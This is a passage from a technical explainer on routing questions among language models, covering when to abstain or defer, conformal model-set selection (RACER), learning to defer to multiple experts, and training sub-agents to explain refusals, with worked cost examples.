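### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on estimates of $p_s$ and $p_g$, and small errors in them can reverse the decision. In the example, switching helps only if the general model is more than three percentage points more accurate than the specialist. If the general model's true accuracy were 72% instead of 75%, the cost of switching would be 3.1, which is higher than the cost of staying with the specialist.

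Measuring such differences takes a lot of data. With 100 graded answers from each model and independent errors, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 6.3 points. Almost 40% of the time, an operator who relied on that sample would estimate an advantage below three points and wrongly keep the specialist.

Overconfidence does more damage. In the tests of Bayesian routing, the standard Granite model got about 25% of its questions wrong while its average confidence was close to 100%. With these penalties, the rule would let nearly all its answers through, and the average penalty would be about 2.5 per question, compared with 1 for refusing every question.

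Error estimates that are right on average can still lead a system to answer questions it should abstain on. Suppose a system gives every question an 8% chance of error. Of every 100 questions, 80 are ordinary, with a 2% chance of error, and 20 are boundary questions, with a 32% chance, so the estimate matches the overall average. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, the system answers everything, at an expected penalty of 0.80 per question. A system that could tell the two groups apart would answer the ordinary questions and abstain on the rest, reducing the expected penalty to 0.36 per question.

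### Doubt that a stronger model could remove

Switching to a stronger model helps only if the uncertainty is reducible, meaning that the stronger model could remove it. The method Peale and colleagues published in May 2026 relies on several human labels for each input to distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 blurry photographs a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog. In one case, people split evenly between the two answers on every photograph. In the other, everyone agrees about each photograph, and half show cats. If one person labels each photograph, both cases give about 50 cat labels and 50 dog labels, so the labels can't distinguish them. If two people label each photograph, their labels agree about half the time in the first case and always in the second. A better model could remove all of the doubt in the second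 case but none in the first.

The method groups inputs by the model's predicted answer and confidence. For each group, it uses a calibration set with multiple labels to estimate how much loss would remain even with a perfect predictor and how much comes from the model's weakness. It applies the penalties for passing a question on and for abstaining only at the last step, so an operator can change them without retraining.

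On artificial data, this method clearly beat a router that considered only total uncertainty. It gained much less on three real datasets, one of images and two of sentence pairs where people disagree about whether one sentence follows from the other. On these datasets, the two kinds of uncertainty tended to rise and fall together, so total uncertainty was a good enough guide. The method beat the simpler router when the underlying model's confidence was inaccurate, but most of the advantage disappeared once Peale and colleagues corrected the confidence. An operator may therefore get most of the benefit from calibration alone.

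A router trained directly to predict the reducible loss sometimes did better than the paper's own router, as long as the measure of loss stayed the same. When the measure changed, the directly trained router got worse and the paper's router did not. On one of the sentence datasets, allowing all three actions gave lower costs than allowing only two.

These tests used the distribution of human labels as the stronger "model", so the fallback was perfect by construction. A real fallback can fail on the same questions as the first model, and it will then leave some of the uncertainty that seems removable.

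### RACER: choosing a set of models

When it is unclear which model is best, a system can also run more than one. RACER, which Hao and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the scores of an existing router to select a set of models. The set is small when one model scores well above the rest and larger when several have similar scores. The system then combines the models' answers by majority or weighted vote.

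The operator chooses a risk level $\alpha$, such as 10%. RACER then uses $n$ calibration queries, for which every model's answer has already been graded, to find how high a score a model needs to enter the set. It picks the strictest cutoff that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of calibration queries whose set misses every competent model}}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 calibration queries and a risk level $\alpha$ of 10%, the cutoff must miss on no more than nine of them. Hao and colleagues prove that the chance of a miss on a new query is then at most $\alpha$, however good or bad the router is, though a poor router gets larger sets. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into sets with a guaranteed error rate.

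The guarantee assumes that calibration queries and live queries are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A new kind of customer, a new topic or an updated model can break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across queries. If 10% of queries are boundary queries, the sets could miss on every one of them and never on the others, with the overall risk still at 10%.

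#### Queries that no model can answer

RACER also has to score the null model, which stands for "none of these". In the tests, its score was 1 minus the highest score of any real model, so it rises when no model stands out. The table shows three invented queries with a cutoff of 0.40:

| Query | Model A | Model B | Model C | Null model | Set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A and B | Combine both answers |
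| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 | A and null | Give A's answer |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Null | Abstain |

The system abstains only if the set contains no real model. Suppose no model can answer query 2, and its set contains model A and the null model. The set counts as a success under the guarantee because it includes the null model, but the user still gets a wrong answer from model A. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how often the system answers questions that fall in a coverage gap.

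A stricter risk level can make this worse. To miss less often, RACER lowers the cutoff and includes more models. At a cutoff of 0.30, it would send query 3 to models A and B instead of abstaining.

#### Results

Hao and colleagues tested RACER with three routers and seven open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The four benchmarks covered school arithmetic, general knowledge in English and in Chinese, and school science. The measured risk stayed close to the chosen level, at between 9.3% and 10.1% on average for a target of 10%. Average accuracy rose for every router:

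| Router | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with RACER |
|---|---|---|
| MLPR | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| KNNR | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| RouterDC | 60.9% | 62.1% |

The best single model averaged 57.1%. MLPR gained the most, 3.6 points, but its results match those of one model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, on all four benchmarks. It had probably collapsed to that model, in which case much of its gain came simply from consulting more than one model. The best router gained 1.2 points.

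A simple table assigning each benchmark's questions to the model that scored highest on it would have matched RACER's best result with one model call per question. Those highest scores were 75.1%, 64.6%, 51.2% and 57.6%, which average 62.1%. However, using such a table would require knowing what kind of question each one is, and this calculation chooses the best models after seeing their scores.

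RACER made up to 58.6% fewer model calls than running all seven models. At that largest reduction, it still called about three models per query. Its better version also beat the full group's combined answer in 10 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that leaving out weak models helps the vote.

A set that contains a competent model can still produce a wrong answer if the other models outvote it. On school arithmetic, tuning typically favoured risk levels of 1% to 3%, but the best accuracy was only 77.9%. The researchers tuned the system for accuracy, which gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. They measured risk, set size and accuracy, but not how often the system abstained when it should have.

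### Learning to defer

Researchers working on "learning to defer" study when a classifier should hand a case to an expert, often a human. For example, a program that identifies skin lesions might classify most cases itself and send others to one of several dermatologists. Developers usually train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that training can focus on the cases the classifier will keep.

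*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that the best rule for a system with a classifier and several experts is to choose whichever is most likely to be right on the case. This rule always chooses one, even if each has only a 30% chance of being right, so a coverage gap remains unless the developers add an option to abstain.

Estimating those chances is harder. A common method treats "defer to expert 1" and "defer to expert 2" as extra answers next to the real ones, and a softmax divides 100% among them all. If $t_j$ is the share that goes to deferring to expert $j$, the estimated chance that the expert is right is

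$$P_j = \frac{t_j}{1 - \sum_i t_i}$$

Suppose two experts are right 90% and 80% of the time on some kind of case. Perfect training would give them shares of 0.333 and 0.296, and the formula would return 90% and 80%. If the second share is instead 0.400 and the first is unchanged, the formula returns 125% and 150%. The error in the second expert's share distorts both estimates, and under the cost rule the first expert's expected loss would be −2.5.

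Verma and colleagues propose a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert. Each estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and an error about one expert doesn't spread to the others through the formula. They report trade-offs between the two methods in practice. They also use conformal prediction to choose a group of experts when asking another person costs little.

#### Why more experts can make a system worse

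Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding an expert can hurt a trained system, although an ideal system could ignore the extra expert. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet and added "dog experts" one at a time. Each expert was right on 85% of images of its own five breeds and 75% of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As the experts together became more capable, the accuracy of the classifier and of the whole system fell.

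They trace this to the extra answers. Each correct expert claims part of the 100%, which leaves less for the real answers and narrows the gap between them. Suppose an image is 60% likely to show one breed and 30% likely to show another:

| Experts, each 85% accurate | Share for the likelier breed | Share for the other breed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 30.0 points |
| 3 | 16.9% | 8.5% | 8.5 points |
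| 10 | 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.2 points |

The more likely breed still ranks first, but the training signal for learning the difference is weaker. The remedy, PiCCE, credits only one expert per training example, the one the system scores highest among those that were right. The total credit given to experts then stays small however many there are. Liu and colleagues report better results with both simulated and real experts.

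The same training method may also neglect the cases where the choice of expert matters most, because it gives more weight to examples that more experts get right. According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), an example's training weight grows with 1 plus the number of experts who get it right. This factor is 5 when four experts are right and 2 when only one is.

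These problems arise because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, so developers cannot train on it directly and have to use a smoother substitute. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) prove limits on how many more mistakes than necessary a system trained with certain substitutes can make. Such proofs don't guarantee good results in practice. For example, the loss that caused trouble in the dog experiment also leads to the best rule in theory, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

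The findings apply most directly to classifiers that are trained together with the deferral rule. Adding a specialist to a pool of already trained language models doesn't retrain the others, so it can't weaken them in this way, but it can still make routing harder.

### A sub-agent that explains its refusal

A specialist that receives the wrong request may be better placed than the router to notice. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained sub-agents at the e-commerce company Shopify to decline unsuitable requests and give the coordinator a reason. The reason belongs to one of four categories:

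- **Ambiguous query:** the request could mean several different things.
- **Insufficient input:** the meaning is clear, but necessary information is missing.
- **Missing capability:** the sub-agent doesn't support what the user wants.
- **Misrouting:** another sub-agent should handle the request.

The coordinator can respond differently to each. In one example, a merchant asked for customers who had visited the shop several times without buying anything. The original sub-agent ignored the repeated visits and returned everyone with no orders. The retrained one replied that the request needed the workflow sub-agent. The coordinator could then have that sub-agent tag the repeat visitors and build the customer group from the tag.

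Another merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The system has no filters for sex or age, but the original sub-agent searched for customer tags with those words, and the assistant reported that no such customers existed. The retrained sub-agent reported a missing capability, so the assistant could explain the limit and suggest other filters.

To create training data, Xie and colleagues used 1,202 human-labelled requests to refine the instructions for four language-model judges, which then labelled 13,800 real interactions. A refusal entered the training data only if all four judges assigned it the same category. On the human-labelled requests, this consensus had a precision of 96.2%, compared with about 90% for the best single judge.

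The tests covered a sub-agent that builds customer groups and another that answers questions about sales and other business figures. A request passed if the output was valid and another language-model judge considered it correct:

| Measure | No abstention training | Instructions only | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 68.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Customer groups, correct meaning | 61.9% | 65.8% | 82.7% |
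| Business figures, correct meaning | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

Telling the sub-agents about the four categories helped much less than training them. Nearly all the improvement came from the customer-group sub-agent, for which the judges expected 23.8% of requests to need a refusal. The figure was below 2% for the other sub-agent, so it had little to gain. Because a correct refusal counts as a pass, a higher pass rate may overstate how many more merchants got the result they wanted.

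Human reviewers also compared EARS with the existing system on 2,000 requests from June 2026, and rated 84% of sessions successful with EARS and 71.5% without it. When the sub-agents declined a request, they were right 93% of the time, but they declined only 70% of the requests they should have. Combined with the reported overall accuracy, also 93%, these figures suggest that roughly 400 of the 2,000 requests needed a refusal. The sub-agents would have caught about 280 of those, missed about 120, and wrongly declined about 20 others.

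Preparing the data and training the sub-agents cost $3,293. Having one judge check every request before it reached a sub-agent would cost about $90,000 a month for 10 million requests, and using all four judges would cost $1.83 million. All the results come from one company's researchers testing its own product.

### Simpler remedies

Before building any of these systems, an operator can try sending every question to the best single model. This removes the router and its faults, and the comparisons of academic and commercial routers show that this baseline is hard to beat. But it fails on every question that only another model can answer, such as the 29 in Lee's test.

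An operator can also keep the specialists and add a general fallback, as ADAPT does for queries that no specialist clearly fits. According to Moslem and Kelleher, BEST-Route can sample several answers from a small model and use a scoring model to pick the best one before it resorts to a larger model.

The fallback's average accuracy is a poor guide to its value, because the fallback receives the questions on which the specialist is likely to fail. In the earlier example of correlated errors, two models were each right 80% of the time but failed together on 12% of questions. The second model therefore fails on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. If the fallback is no better than the specialist on the flagged questions, switching to it costs money without improving accuracy.

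The fallback's answer needs a check as well. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) outlines a design in which a small model answers first. The system checks the model's uncertainty and the format of its output, tries to repair a faulty answer, and escalates to a large model if the repair fails. In this design, the large model's answer goes to the user without the same checks. A format check would also miss many errors, since "42 tablets" is as well formed as "15 tablets".

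If testing reveals a real coverage gap, the direct repair is to add a specialist, provided that the router uses it. The operator also has to recalibrate any threshold that depends on the pool of models. With RACER, for example, the operator has to run the new model on the calibration queries, because it may be able to answer some that no other model could.

### Sending the case to a person

A person can fill a coverage gap that no model in the pool can. Sharma and Mehta suggest human approval for risky actions such as payments, triggered by high uncertainty or by a separate score for policy risk. But people also make mistakes and have specialties, so a doctor who reviews the pharmacist's question may confirm the dose and miss the legal limit. In the Shopify study, pairs of experts judging the same answers reached an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level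 expected by chance.

Human time is also limited. If a system receives 10,000 queries a day and flags 8% of them, reviewers get 800 cases. Five reviewers who each handle 100 cases a day would fall 300 further behind every day. The delay adds to the cost of escalation and can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a reviewer is right 98% of the time, an error costs 10, and a review costs 0.5. Escalation then has an expected cost of $10 \times 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.7$, which is better than abstaining at a cost of 1. If waiting adds 0.4, the total is 1.1, and the system should abstain.

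*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for language models that pass cases to overloaded experts. The system has to learn how accurate its decisions are from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. The missing feedback can hide serious errors. If reviewers see only low-confidence cases, they never see a confident answer of 42 tablets, and the system can't learn that such answers are wrong.

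Reviewers could find some of these errors by checking a small random sample of confident answers. With 9,200 unflagged answers a day, checking 1% would take 92 reviews. If 2% of the confident answers were wrong, the reviewers would see about two errors a day, and about 180 others would still reach users.
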